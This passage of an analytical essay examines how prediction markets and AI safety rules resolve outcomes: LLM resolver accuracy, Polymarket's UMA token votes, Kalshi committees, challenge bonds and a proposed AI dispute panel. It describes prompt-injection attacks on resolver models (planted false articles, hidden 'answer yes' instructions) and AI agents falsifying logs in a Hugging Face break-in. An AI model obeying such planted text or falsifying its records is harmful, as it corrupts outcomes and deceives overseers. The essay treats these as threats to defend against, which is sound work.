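| Sports | 269 | 92.9% |
| Elections | 80 | 91.3% |
| Entertainment | 230 | 87.8% |
| Politics | 311 | 79.4% |
| Crypto | 59 | 66.1% |
| Science and technology | 10 | 60.0% |
| Companies | 50 | 58.0% |

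Most questions about AI would probably fall into the last two rows, though 60 questions are too few for a precise estimate. One model alone was right on 95% of election questions, and the vote sometimes overruled it.

Kota sorts the errors into five types, four of which can occur without any debate. In a retrieval failure, the search misses the decisive source. For example, all three models answered that the actor Glen Powell would not host *Saturday Night Live*, because none of the ten articles in the packet mentioned that he would. In an error about time, the models had only old forecasts of the S&P 500 and took the lack of later reports as evidence that the index had not passed 6,699.99. Models also invent things, as when one was asked whether the word "Star" appeared in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album and treated Star as the name of a performer.

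The fourth type is a bias that all the models share. One question was about an $800 billion cut to Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Sources in its packet implied that a budget bill would cut about $825 billion, but all three models answered "no" because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

In all four examples the correct answer was "yes". A model that has to choose between "yes" and "no" may treat missing evidence as a "no", which in a safety rule means a missed trigger. Kota recommends allowing a third answer, "insufficient evidence". This would also help with questions that people try to settle too early. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the observed challenges were to outcomes proposed before the specified time.

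### Debate among the models

In a second version of the experiment, each model could revise its answer after seeing the other two models' answers and reasons. The majority of the final answers was right only 76.11% of the time. Kota's explanation is that confident but wrong arguments persuaded models that had been right, which is the fifth type of error. A model can check an argument about arithmetic step by step, but it can't check the meaning of an ambiguous news report that way. The OpenAI model's behaviour fits this explanation, since it gave up 26 right answers and only 16 wrong ones.

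But persuasion can't explain most of the drop. The models changed only 88 of their 3,567 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, and averaged about 76% correct both before and after the debate. They may have started out worse because the first-round instructions differed slightly from those in the voting experiment. The experiment shows that debate didn't help, but not that it did much harm. On questions where the models had disagreed at first, the final answer was right only 54% of the time.

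### Which answers to accept without a check

Disagreement is still useful as a warning. In the voting experiment, the majority was right 88.34% of the time when all three models agreed and 57.82% when they disagreed. Kota also divided the questions at the median of the models' average confidence, 0.91. The models were right on 97.87% of the 563 questions (47% of the total) where they agreed and their confidence was high.

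A platform could settle that group automatically and send the rest to human reviewers. The table shows what different policies would mean for 1,000 similar cases, assuming reviewers are always right and take 13 minutes per case.

| What the models settle alone | Cases settled | Wrong outcomes | Cases for people | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 171 | 0 | 0 |
| All unanimous cases | 823 | 96 | 177 | 38 |
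| Unanimous cases with high confidence | 474 | 10 | 526 | 114 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 217 |

The best policy depends on how much an error costs. Let e be the models' error rate in a group of cases, h the error rate of the people who would check them, L the cost of a wrong outcome and H the cost of a check. The models should settle the group alone when

(e − h)L < H.

At $46 an hour, a 13-minute check costs about $10. If people make no mistakes, the limits are as follows.

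| Group | Models' error rate | Settle automatically if an error costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 2.1% | $470 |
| Unanimous, low confidence | 24.6% | $41 |
| Split | 42.2% | $24 |

The first limit is $470 because people would have to check about 47 of these cases, at $10 each, to find one error. If the people were wrong 1% of the time, the limit would rise to about $880. Above the limit, the platform can try a stricter confidence threshold, but Kota's data has too few questions to measure how well that would work. The most confident tenth contains only about 119, and even if the resolver got all of them right, its true error rate could still be 2.5%.

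A safety rule needs a different limit on the chance of error for each answer. Suppose a needless restriction costs $200, a missed danger costs 19 times as much, or $3,800, and a check costs $10, as before. The models may then impose the restriction alone if the chance that they are wrong is below 10/200, or 5%. To decide alone that no restriction is needed, the chance must be below 10/3,800, or about 0.26%. Kota's best group meets the first standard but not the second. The real costs would usually be much higher, so a person should check both answers, but an automated resolver can begin a temporary restriction in the meantime.

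The 97.87% is probably somewhat too high, because Kota chose the confidence threshold using the same questions that measured its accuracy. The questions also came from only 703 separate markets, so some errors are likely to occur together. A platform should set its threshold using one group of past cases, test it on another, and repeat both steps whenever it changes the models.

Newer systems do better. Bosse and colleagues used three copies of a web-searching agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and a Claude Opus 4.5 agent for cases where the copies disagreed, which happened on 131 of 1,499 questions. The expert checked 100 questions chosen at random and found four errors. Bosse and colleagues estimate the system's error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% range of 1.6% to 9.8%, but they had first discarded any question that looked hard to resolve. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*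 reports 89.30% accuracy for a single GPT-4o system on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. Kota points out that these were heavily traded markets, which tend to get more news coverage.

Three of the 100 questions should have been cancelled because the required data were not available, but the newer system recognised only one of them. On their own, the Gemini agents would not have cancelled any of the 100. They tended to accept search results without checking whether the rule allowed the source.

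### Agreement with a disputed outcome

Models might also help with disputes. Wen and colleagues' models could hardly predict disputes from a market's rules, but they did better at finding the right answer once a dispute had begun. The researchers tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had reached a final outcome. On Polymarket, a vote by holders of a digital token can decide such disputes. Each model answered three times, and the researchers used its majority answer.

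DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the final outcome in 232 cases, or 89.58%. Qwen Max agreed in 89.19%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.03%, and two versions of GPT-4o in 78.38% and 71.43%. Consistency was a poor guide to agreement. The lower-scoring GPT-4o version gave the same answer all three times in 86% of cases, so asking it again would rarely have exposed a mistake.

These figures measure agreement with the outcome, which can itself be wrong. Liu and colleagues describe a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April 2025. The contract, which drew about $7 million in trading, paid "Yes" although the two countries had not reached a qualifying agreement. In a test like this one, a model that correctly answered "No" would be marked wrong. If 90% of the final outcomes were right, a model that agreed with 89.58% of them could have a true accuracy anywhere from about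 80% to almost 100%, depending on how many of the voters' mistakes it shared.

The models may also have seen information that revealed the result. Wen and colleagues told them to use only information from before the decision, but nothing else kept them from reading later pages. Earlier pages can also reveal the likely result, because by the time of a vote, news articles may have described the dispute, voters may have announced their intentions, and the market price shows how traders expect the vote to go. A model with this information could predict the vote without working out what happened.

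Some of the cases were probably easy as well. The typical record Wen and colleagues describe has a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a result. If the first proposal merely came too early, the second may have been obvious. A better test would use pages saved before the first challenge and have experts decide each case without seeing the vote. It would also report premature proposals separately.

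### Fixing the model and prompt in advance

Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who works with a16z's research lab, wants to use models for the hardest contracts too. He makes the proposal in *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, which a16z crypto posted on 22 January 2026, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. Whoever creates a contract would also choose the exact model version, its prompt and the sources it may use, and record these choices on a blockchain so that nobody can change them later. Traders could inspect everything before they bet, and when the contract ends, the model would decide who gets paid.

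Hall argues that a model would be a more neutral resolver than a committee or a token vote, because it owns no tokens and can't take a bribe. He also argues that it would be more transparent, because the platform couldn't change the procedure after people had bet. He accepts that models make mistakes but thinks traders can account for a known model's tendencies in the price. That doesn't help the people a safety rule protects.

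Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects that a model can give different answers to the same prompt, because small variations in the order of calculations can change the output. A trader who lost could run the model again and get the opposite result. Results from Bosse and colleagues suggest this would happen fairly often. Two of their Gemini agents had identical prompts but disagreed on 70 of the 1,499 questions.

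According to Bankless, the company EigenAI claims to have obtained identical outputs in 10,000 test runs by using the same type of chip and controlling the order of the calculations. A web search can return different pages the next day, so the platform also has to save the pages the model read. Even then, a rerun shows only that the platform followed the procedure, not that the answer is right.

Planted evidence is a more serious threat. Hall admits that someone could place false stories in the sources named in a prompt, and recommends using several different sources. An attacker can also hide instructions in a document, such as a line telling any AI reader to answer "yes". *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) therefore recommends testing resolvers against false and conflicting sources and letting them decline to answer. Kota tested neither kind of attack, so the 97.87% applies only when nobody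 is trying to deceive the models. A false article that persuades two of the three models will cause a split, which sends the case to a person, but one that persuades all three may make the case look like one of the safest to settle automatically.

Transparency makes such attacks easier to prepare, because an attacker who knows the model and the prompt can privately test hundreds of false articles and publish the one that works best. An attacker could not do this with a human committee. The platform can make this harder by recording a list of several models and drawing one at random after it has saved the evidence. It should also send a case to a person if any source contains text addressed to an AI.

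A fixed model also becomes outdated. A contract may run for years, and the developer may withdraw the model before it ends. The platform can avoid this by keeping its own copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. But attackers would have years to learn that model's weaknesses, while better models came out. As with a benchmark, the contract should name a successor in advance.

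Hall's proposal is vaguest about appeals. a16z crypto wants people to set general rules, including rules for handling obviously wrong answers, instead of judging individual cases. But somebody would still have to judge individual cases to decide whether an answer is obviously wrong. The fixed model's answer should therefore be provisional, at least when the stakes are high.

### AI evaluations and incidents

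An ordinary program can make many decisions about AI evaluations without a language model. It can check the signature on a result file and compare the number of solved tasks with a threshold. It does this the same way every time and can't follow instructions hidden in the file. Kota similarly recommends getting cryptocurrency prices by querying a price database directly, which is more reliable than a web search.

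| Task | Who should settle it |
|---|---|
| Compare a signed result with a threshold | A program, with a person handling missing or damaged files |
| Check that a report states the model version, harness and settings | A language model, with a person handling incomplete reports |
| Match several reports of the same incident | A language model, with a person checking a sample |
| Decide whether an incident meets a legal definition | A person, using records that a language model has collected |
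| Decide that a dangerous ability is absent | A person |

Incidents are a harder test than most of Kota's questions because the decisive records are often private. If three models with web access had been asked on 31 July 2026 whether AI models had made at least five break-ins that year, they would probably all have wrongly answered "no" with high confidence, because only four break-ins were public. Routing by agreement can't catch this error because all three models lack the same records.

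An AI agent can falsify entries in its logs, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. It could also leave instructions there for the model that later reads them as a resolver. This is one more reason for the resolver to rely first on records that the agent can't edit.

Neither Kota nor Bosse and colleagues tested whether a model is fair when it judges its own developer. The developer has money at stake, and training could bias the model in the developer's favour without anybody intending it. If the developer also runs the model on its own servers, the developer may be able to see the case and change the model before it answers.

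The problem could arise in a market that *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes for betting on which AI model is better at a task. Traders submit test questions with answers, and the models' results on them determine each model's chance of being declared the winner. A language model checks the submissions, though traders can stake money to dispute its decisions. If one of the competing companies had built the checker, its own model would help choose the questions that decide the contest. The proposal is theoretical, and Hossain and colleagues did not run such a market.

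One way to test for favouritism is to give a model the same case twice, with the companies' names swapped. If it finds a violation in 30 of 200 cases under a rival's name but only 18 under its developer's, the name is affecting its answers. The test would miss favouritism that depends on recognising a model's writing style. Until there is better evidence, a resolver should not use a model to judge the developer that made it or a direct competitor. For questions about the leading AI companies, that rules out most of the strongest models, so a person will usually have to decide.

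Rare events are also difficult to automate because there are few cases to test the resolver on. As with tests for rule-breaking, showing that the error rate is probably below 1% takes about 300 cases in a row without an error. A large exchange can collect that many within weeks. At the 2026 rate of eight known break-ins a year, collecting 300 break-ins would take more than 37 years, and the platform would have replaced the models many times by then.

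## Setting up human review of disputed outcomes

People will have to settle some disputes, however good the sources and programs are. Two evaluators may report different counts, or a developer may insist that a break-in fell outside the rule's definition. The review procedure has to be in place before a dispute begins, because once money or a product launch is at stake, each party will favour whatever procedure helps its own case.

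The procedure should specify who may challenge an outcome, what a challenge costs and how long people have to file one. It should also specify who decides, what evidence they see, which conflicts of interest exclude them and whether they must give written reasons. It should cover appeals, when a decision becomes final, and what happens to a payout or restriction in the meantime. Polymarket, Kalshi and the credit default swap market handle these matters very differently.

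### Polymarket's token-holder vote

UMA, a separate service, runs the token-holder votes on Polymarket's disputes. The guide published by Polymarket describes four steps:

1. A proposer names the winning outcome and posts a bond, usually $750, which the proposer loses if the outcome is wrong.
2. Anyone can challenge the proposal within two hours by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the outcome stands.
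3. After a first challenge, somebody makes a new proposal.
4. After a second challenge, people debate the case for 24 to 48 hours on Discord, a chat service. UMA's token holders then vote, which takes about 48 hours.

A correct proposal usually earns $5, according to Polymarket Guide's *How Do Markets Resolve?*. A proposer who wants only that reward, and expects somebody to catch every mistake, should be at least 99.3% sure (750/755), because a wrong proposal loses $750. But a trader who would win $50,000 from a false outcome can profit from proposing it if the chance that nobody objects within two hours is above about 1.5%. UMA describes a whitelist for Polymarket's newer contracts that partly addresses this. Proposers need at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95% to join.

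Voters lock up, or "stake", their tokens, and each staked token counts as one vote. UMA's *FAQs* explain that voters first submit their votes in scrambled form and reveal them a day later, so nobody can copy another voter's answer. An answer wins if 65% of the staked tokens support it, though until May 2025 a simple majority was enough. If no answer reaches 65%, the same voters vote again.

Anyone who votes against the winning answer, or doesn't vote, loses 0.1% of their stake. UMA's *DVM 2.0* explains that the voters who supported the winning answer share this money in proportion to their stakes. UMA has no separate record of the truth, so a "wrong" vote is just a minority vote. In theory, people who can't see each other's votes will choose the true answer because they expect everyone else to. But if they expect the others to get it wrong, the same penalty discourages them from voting for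 the truth.

The penalty is also small compared with many bets. Suppose a voter has staked $100,000 worth of tokens and 80% of the staked tokens support the winning answer. Voting with the majority earns the voter $25, and voting against it costs $100, a difference of $125. If the voter has also bet $50,000 on the other answer, a 0.25% chance of changing the result is worth the same $125.

The Wall Street Journal compared UMA's votes with Polymarket's trading records over a year. It linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes.

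The first two figures are probably too low, because most voters are anonymous and may have accounts that the newspaper couldn't link to them. But the figures don't show how often a conflict of interest changed a result. One voter with a few tokens and a $10 bet is enough for a dispute to be counted among the 300. A better test would be to recount each vote without the voters who had bet on the outcome, and see how many results changed.

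A spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. Polymarket replied that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote and that the system spreads authority widely. The 0.2% figure shows that most contracts are easy to settle, but it doesn't measure how fairly voters decide the hard ones. The claim that authority is spread widely is hard to reconcile with ten wallets holding most of the votes.

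UMA argues that an attacker would need 65% of all its tokens, and that a corrupt result would destroy the tokens' value. However, the threshold applies only to staked tokens, and a large holder who has bet on the outcome doesn't have to buy any. A group with just over 35% of the staked tokens can also block an answer, at least for a while.

A voter who calls himself Scout defended the conflicts of interest. He sat on the committee of UMA.rocks, a pool that cast about 8% of votes in recent disputes, and admitted that he routinely bet on disputes while taking part in the votes. He told the Journal that voters with nothing at stake spend at most five minutes on research. He may be right about the effort, but a bettor has a reason to look hardest for evidence that supports his bet. Paying reviewers a fixed fee for a written decision would reward effort without that bias.

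A nearly unanimous vote can also be wrong. Astral Codex Ten recounts how holders of "Yes" in the contract on Ukraine's mineral deal waited until Polymarket's staff were away to lobby the voters. Two minutes before voting ended, an employee announced that the company favoured "No". Voters nearly always follow such announcements, but this one came too late to change the result. Polymarket therefore switched to "Yes", and 99% of the votes were for "Yes".

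### Who can afford to challenge

Garrick Wilhelm, a trader in Canada, bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not agree to a ceasefire. Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government, and 87% of the UMA votes were for counting it as covering Hezbollah. The Journal reports that Wilhelm thought the voters had misread the rules.

Whether a trader in his position should pay to challenge a proposal depends on the bond. Let p be the chance that a challenge succeeds, G what the challenger gains if it does, and B the bond. If a successful challenger simply gets the bond back, a challenge is worthwhile on average when

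pG > (1 − p)B, or p > B / (B + G).

If challenging an outcome requires a $750 bond, a trader with $567 at stake needs a 57% chance of winning the challenge to break even, while one with $50,000 at stake needs only a 1.5% chance. A large trader can therefore afford to challenge almost any outcome.

UMA improves these odds by giving a successful challenger half of the proposer's bond, or $375. The condition becomes

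p > B / (1.5B + G).

The reward helps small traders most, and it gives people who haven't bet a reason to catch obvious mistakes. But a case reaches a vote only after two challenges. The last column applies when one person pays for both challenges and wins or loses both bonds together.

| Gain from a successful challenge | No reward | UMA's reward | UMA's reward, two challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
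| Nothing | Never worthwhile | 67% | 67% |
| $40 | 95% | 64% | 66% |
| $567 | 57% | 44% | 53% |
| $50,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.9% |

A bond would work badly for people harmed by an AI incident. Suppose an AI billing system overcharges 10,000 people by $40 each, and its developer reports the error as too minor to count. Even with UMA's reward, each victim would need a 64% chance of winning to justify a challenge. A victim with $300 in the bank couldn't post the bond, however good the evidence. If the victims could act together, their combined $400,000 loss would justify a challenge with a 0.2% chance of success.

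Victims may also gain nothing personally from a successful challenge, because a restriction on the system mainly protects other people. The developer might lose $20 million from the same restriction, so it would pay the $750 to contest it even with a one in 20,000 chance of winning. A fixed bond would therefore exclude many victims with strong cases and hardly discourage the developer from bringing weak ones.

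Victims should be able to challenge for free, and a consumer group or public advocate should be able to act for all of them. A clerk can reject complaints that contain no evidence. The developer's bond can be a fixed share of what the restriction would cost it. If the developer loses its bond when a challenge fails and gets no reward beyond avoiding that cost when it succeeds, a 10% bond makes a challenge worthwhile only when its chance of winning is above 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, whatever the sum at stake.

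The dispute window also needs to be longer than Polymarket's two hours, which may be enough for a football result that thousands of bettors are watching. A patient harmed by an AI system may not learn of the harm for weeks, so the window should open when the affected people receive notice.

### Committees and expert panels

Kalshi decides disputes itself. According to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, Kalshi's markets team declares outcomes, and traders can request a settlement but can't force one. Ambiguous or disputed cases can go to an Outcome Review Committee. Kalshi's rulebook (Kalshi, 2025) requires the committee to have three members, at least two of whom must be public directors, meaning board members without material ties to the exchange. A member with an interest in a case must disclose it and may not discuss or vote on the case.

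The recusal rule is a clear advantage over UMA's vote. But members serve for one year, and Kalshi can remove them without cause. A company with the same owner as the exchange also trades there for profit, so a decision could make or lose it money. The rulebook requires the company to keep separate data, systems and premises, but at least one Kalshi employee sits on its board.

Credit default swaps are contracts that pay out when a company or country defaults on its debt. Committees run under the rules of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) decide whether a default has occurred. A full committee has 15 voting members, ten dealers and five investment firms, and 12 must agree on the most important questions. If they can't, the case can go to three outside experts. When UMA's voters fail to agree, they get the same case back.

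The firms on these committees understand the contracts because they trade them, but that trading is also their main conflict of interest. a16z crypto notes that critics accuse the committees of secrecy, conflicts of interest and inconsistent decisions. It calls ISDA's 2024 review of the process, conducted by an outside law firm, remarkably candid. The review recommended adding independent members and explaining decisions more fully. Both changes would make it easier to tell whether a firm had voted for its own trading position.

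Some forecasting questions rely on a panel's opinion because no other source exists. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, has asked whether most of its panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) exists. Polling a panel avoids the need to choose one benchmark, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology.

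The result also depends on who answers. If 55% of a large group of experts think such AI exists, there is about a 26% chance that a random sample of 60 won't have a majority for that view. The organiser should fix the panel's membership, the wording and the date of the vote in advance. Even then, the method is better for comparing forecasters than for deciding whether to restrict a particular model.

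### When the dispute is about a word

One of Polymarket's best-known disputes was over whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. Wen and colleagues put the trading volume at over $200 million. Zelensky went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The BBC and the New York Post called it a suit, but some traders objected that he wore no tie and that the jacket and trousers didn't match. Traders proposed and challenged both answers, and UMA's voters chose "No". UMA's co-founder denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

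Astral Codex Ten explains that the voters had already ruled that an earlier jacket was not a suit, when most news outlets were avoiding the word "suit". More outlets later began to use it, so press coverage conflicted with the precedent. A menswear writer told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people wouldn't think of it as one.

Everyone had seen the photographs, so more evidence would not have helped. Only someone with the authority to define "suit" could have ended the argument. A tailor could have established whether the jacket and trousers matched, but could not have decided whether they had to match for the outfit to count as a suit.

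A panel can identify a dispute about the meaning of a word by asking both sides to describe what happened without using that word. Suppose a developer and a victim agree that an AI agent found a password in a public file and used it to enter a server, but disagree about whether this was "unauthorised access". More logs won't settle this, so the panel should choose the meaning that best serves the rule's purpose, publish its reasons and apply that meaning in later cases.

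Sometimes whether the disputed word applies also depends on future events. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) describes a contract that required a "permanent" end to hostilities between the United States and Iran. The two countries had announced an interim agreement, and UMA's voters had to decide whether it counted. Nobody can know on the day of an agreement whether peace will last. The drafter could instead have required an agreement with no end date.

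When neither reading of a bet's terms is clearly right, the bet may need a neutral outcome. UMA's voters can choose a 50-50 result, which Polymarket says they rarely use. A trader who bought "Yes" at 10 cents then receives 50 cents, so anyone with cheap shares has a reason to make the result look ambiguous.

Paying everyone at the last market price reduces that incentive. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that after Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, died, Kalshi did this in a market with about $21.7 million in trading. Kalshi then extended the rule to other contracts about a person who dies, and let its Outcome Review Committee set a fair value if necessary. An average over the previous day would be safer than the last price, which one late trade can move.

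### How reliable reviewers are

Reviewers with no conflict of interest still disagree. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, sent 882 papers to two separate committees, which reached opposite decisions on 23% of them. If both had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%, so they agreed more often than chance would predict but were far from consistent.

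A review panel with a good rule should be more consistent than peer reviewers, because whether a model solved 12 tasks is a clearer question than whether a paper deserves publication. But the panel sees only the cases that were hard enough to cause a dispute, which could make it less consistent.

If an appeals panel simply hears the case again and disagrees with the first panel as often as the conference committees disagreed with each other, it will reverse 23% of decisions even when nothing went wrong the first time. The losing side would then have good reason to appeal every decision. An appeal should therefore require new evidence or a specific error in the first decision.

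Reviewers may also trust a machine too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right grade about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

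A person who reviews a doubtful case from an automated resolver may still get it wrong, for example by accepting the resolver's incorrect answer. Reviewers should write down their own answers before they see the resolver's. The organiser can also include some old cases with a deliberately wrong resolver answer and count how often reviewers accept it.

Pressure from the parties can bias reviewers too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a system that assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. Under this system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories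 reduced their emissions.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. Still, an AI regulator could copy the whole arrangement by collecting a fee from every developer, assigning reviewers at random and having a second group repeat some of their work.

Reviewers should avoid private contact with the parties. UMA warns its voters that people who comment on a dispute may be trying to influence the vote for their own profit. A clerk can instead collect written arguments and show each side what the other submitted. Publishing the reviewers' names only after the decision would protect them from some pressure and still let outsiders check for conflicts of interest.

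### Correcting a decision later

On Polymarket, if nobody challenges an outcome within two hours, it can no longer be challenged and the winners can collect their money. The Journal reports that Polymarket has occasionally overruled UMA's voters, but traders who discover an error after the payout may have to go to court.

Two traders sued over the market on whether Strategy would sell bitcoin. According to ReadWrite's *Polymarket lawsuit challenges Bitcoin market resolution rules*, they claim Polymarket changed the rule after Strategy had sold 32 bitcoin. They say a late clarification required public confirmation of the sale before the deadline, and that trading continued afterwards. No court has ruled on these claims.

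Polymarket's guide forbids clarifications that change a question's fundamental intent, but the company writes the clarifications itself. A review panel should weigh any clarification issued after the event as an argument and be free to reject it.

Even a regulated exchange can find a decision hard to reverse. In 2026 a Michigan court ordered Kalshi to cancel some residents' sports trades. The CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) directed the exchange to honour the open trades instead. Law360's *Kalshi Unwound Mich. Trades Before CFTC Order, Court Told* reports that Kalshi had already cancelled them and said it could not reinstate them. A procedure should therefore specify which authority prevails and, where possible, delay irreversible steps until the appeal period ends.

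A short delay before payout costs little. Suppose 0.2% of payouts are wrong and a three-day wait would reveal half of the errors. On a $1,000 payout, the wait would prevent an average loss of $1 and cost the winner 41 cents in interest at 5% a year. If fewer than about 0.08% of payouts were wrong, the wait would cost more than it saved.

A mistaken pause on an AI system is easier to correct than a missed danger, but it costs more the longer the review takes. A faster review panel therefore makes it reasonable to pause on weaker evidence. Suppose that a pause costs $1 million a day and a missed danger costs $200 million. With a two-week review, a mistaken pause costs $14 million, so pausing is cheaper on average if the chance of danger is above 14/214, or 6.5%. With a 90-day review, the threshold rises to 90/290, or 31%.

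Lifting a pause can be irreversible. If the developer then publishes an open-weight version of the model, nobody can recall the copies. The panel should therefore require stronger evidence before allowing publication than before letting the developer resume a service that can be switched off again.

A final decision can still allow a new ruling when the facts change. On 1 March 2012, an ISDA committee ruled that Greece's debt restructuring had not yet triggered payouts on credit default swaps. Eight days later, after Greece moved to force the remaining bondholders to accept losses, the committee ruled that it had. A ruling that an AI model is below a danger threshold should likewise cover only the version and settings that the panel examined.

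### A panel for AI disputes

Several existing bodies already do part of this work, but none is ready to decide all these disputes. The UK's AI Security Institute tests unreleased models with their developers' cooperation, but it can't force developers to give it access. The EU's scientific panel of independent experts can warn regulators about risks from general AI models, but it doesn't decide disputes between developers and evaluators. METR's staff helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

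For incidents, the best model may be the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aircraft accidents but doesn't punish anyone. Manufacturers' engineers help establish the facts, while the board writes the conclusions and can revise them if new evidence appears. Its full investigations often take a year or more, so a panel reviewing AI incidents would need to issue a provisional decision much sooner.

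A panel of five would be enough to cover the necessary skills. For a disputed evaluation, it needs a statistician and people who can inspect the harness and grader. For an incident, it needs security investigators, a lawyer who can interpret the reporting duty, and someone who knows the affected field, such as medicine. People who have recently worked for the developer or a direct competitor, or who own shares in either, should not vote.

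| Choice | Disputed evaluation | Disputed incident |
|---|---|---|
| Who may challenge | Developer, evaluators and regulator | The same parties, victims and groups acting for them |
| Cost | The developer posts a bond equal to a fixed share of the restriction's cost | The same for the developer, and nothing for victims |
| Time to challenge | 14 days after the regulator receives the result | 30 days after the affected person receives notice |
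| Evidence | All answers and marks, the harness, and enough access to rerun the test | Original logs from the developer and the victim, and interviews with staff |
| Until the decision | An existing restriction stays in force | The developer keeps the affected activity switched off |
| Provisional decision | Within 14 days | Within 30 days |
| Appeal | To different reviewers, for new evidence or a specific error | The same |

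The written decision should separate what happened, what the rule means and how it applies, so an appeal can address the part that went wrong. The public version can leave out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but the parties and the regulator should see the full reasons.

The panel must also decide how much of a disputed test to recheck. Suppose a restriction applies to any model that solves at least 12 of 40 tasks, and a model solved exactly 12. The developer will ask the panel to recheck those 12, because overturning one pass would end the restriction. If one mark in 20 is wrong, the 12 passes contain 0.6 errors on average and the 28 failures contain 1.4. Rechecking only the passes would lower the score by 0.6 on average, while rechecking every answer would raise it by 0.8. The panel should therefore recheck all 40.

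Finding enough independent experts may be the hardest part. If 40 people have the right skills and 24 of them have ties to the developer or a competitor, only 16 can vote. With ten disputes a year and five seats on each panel, each of them would serve about three times a year. The other 24 can still give evidence and answer the panel's technical questions if they disclose their ties and leave before the panel discusses its decision.
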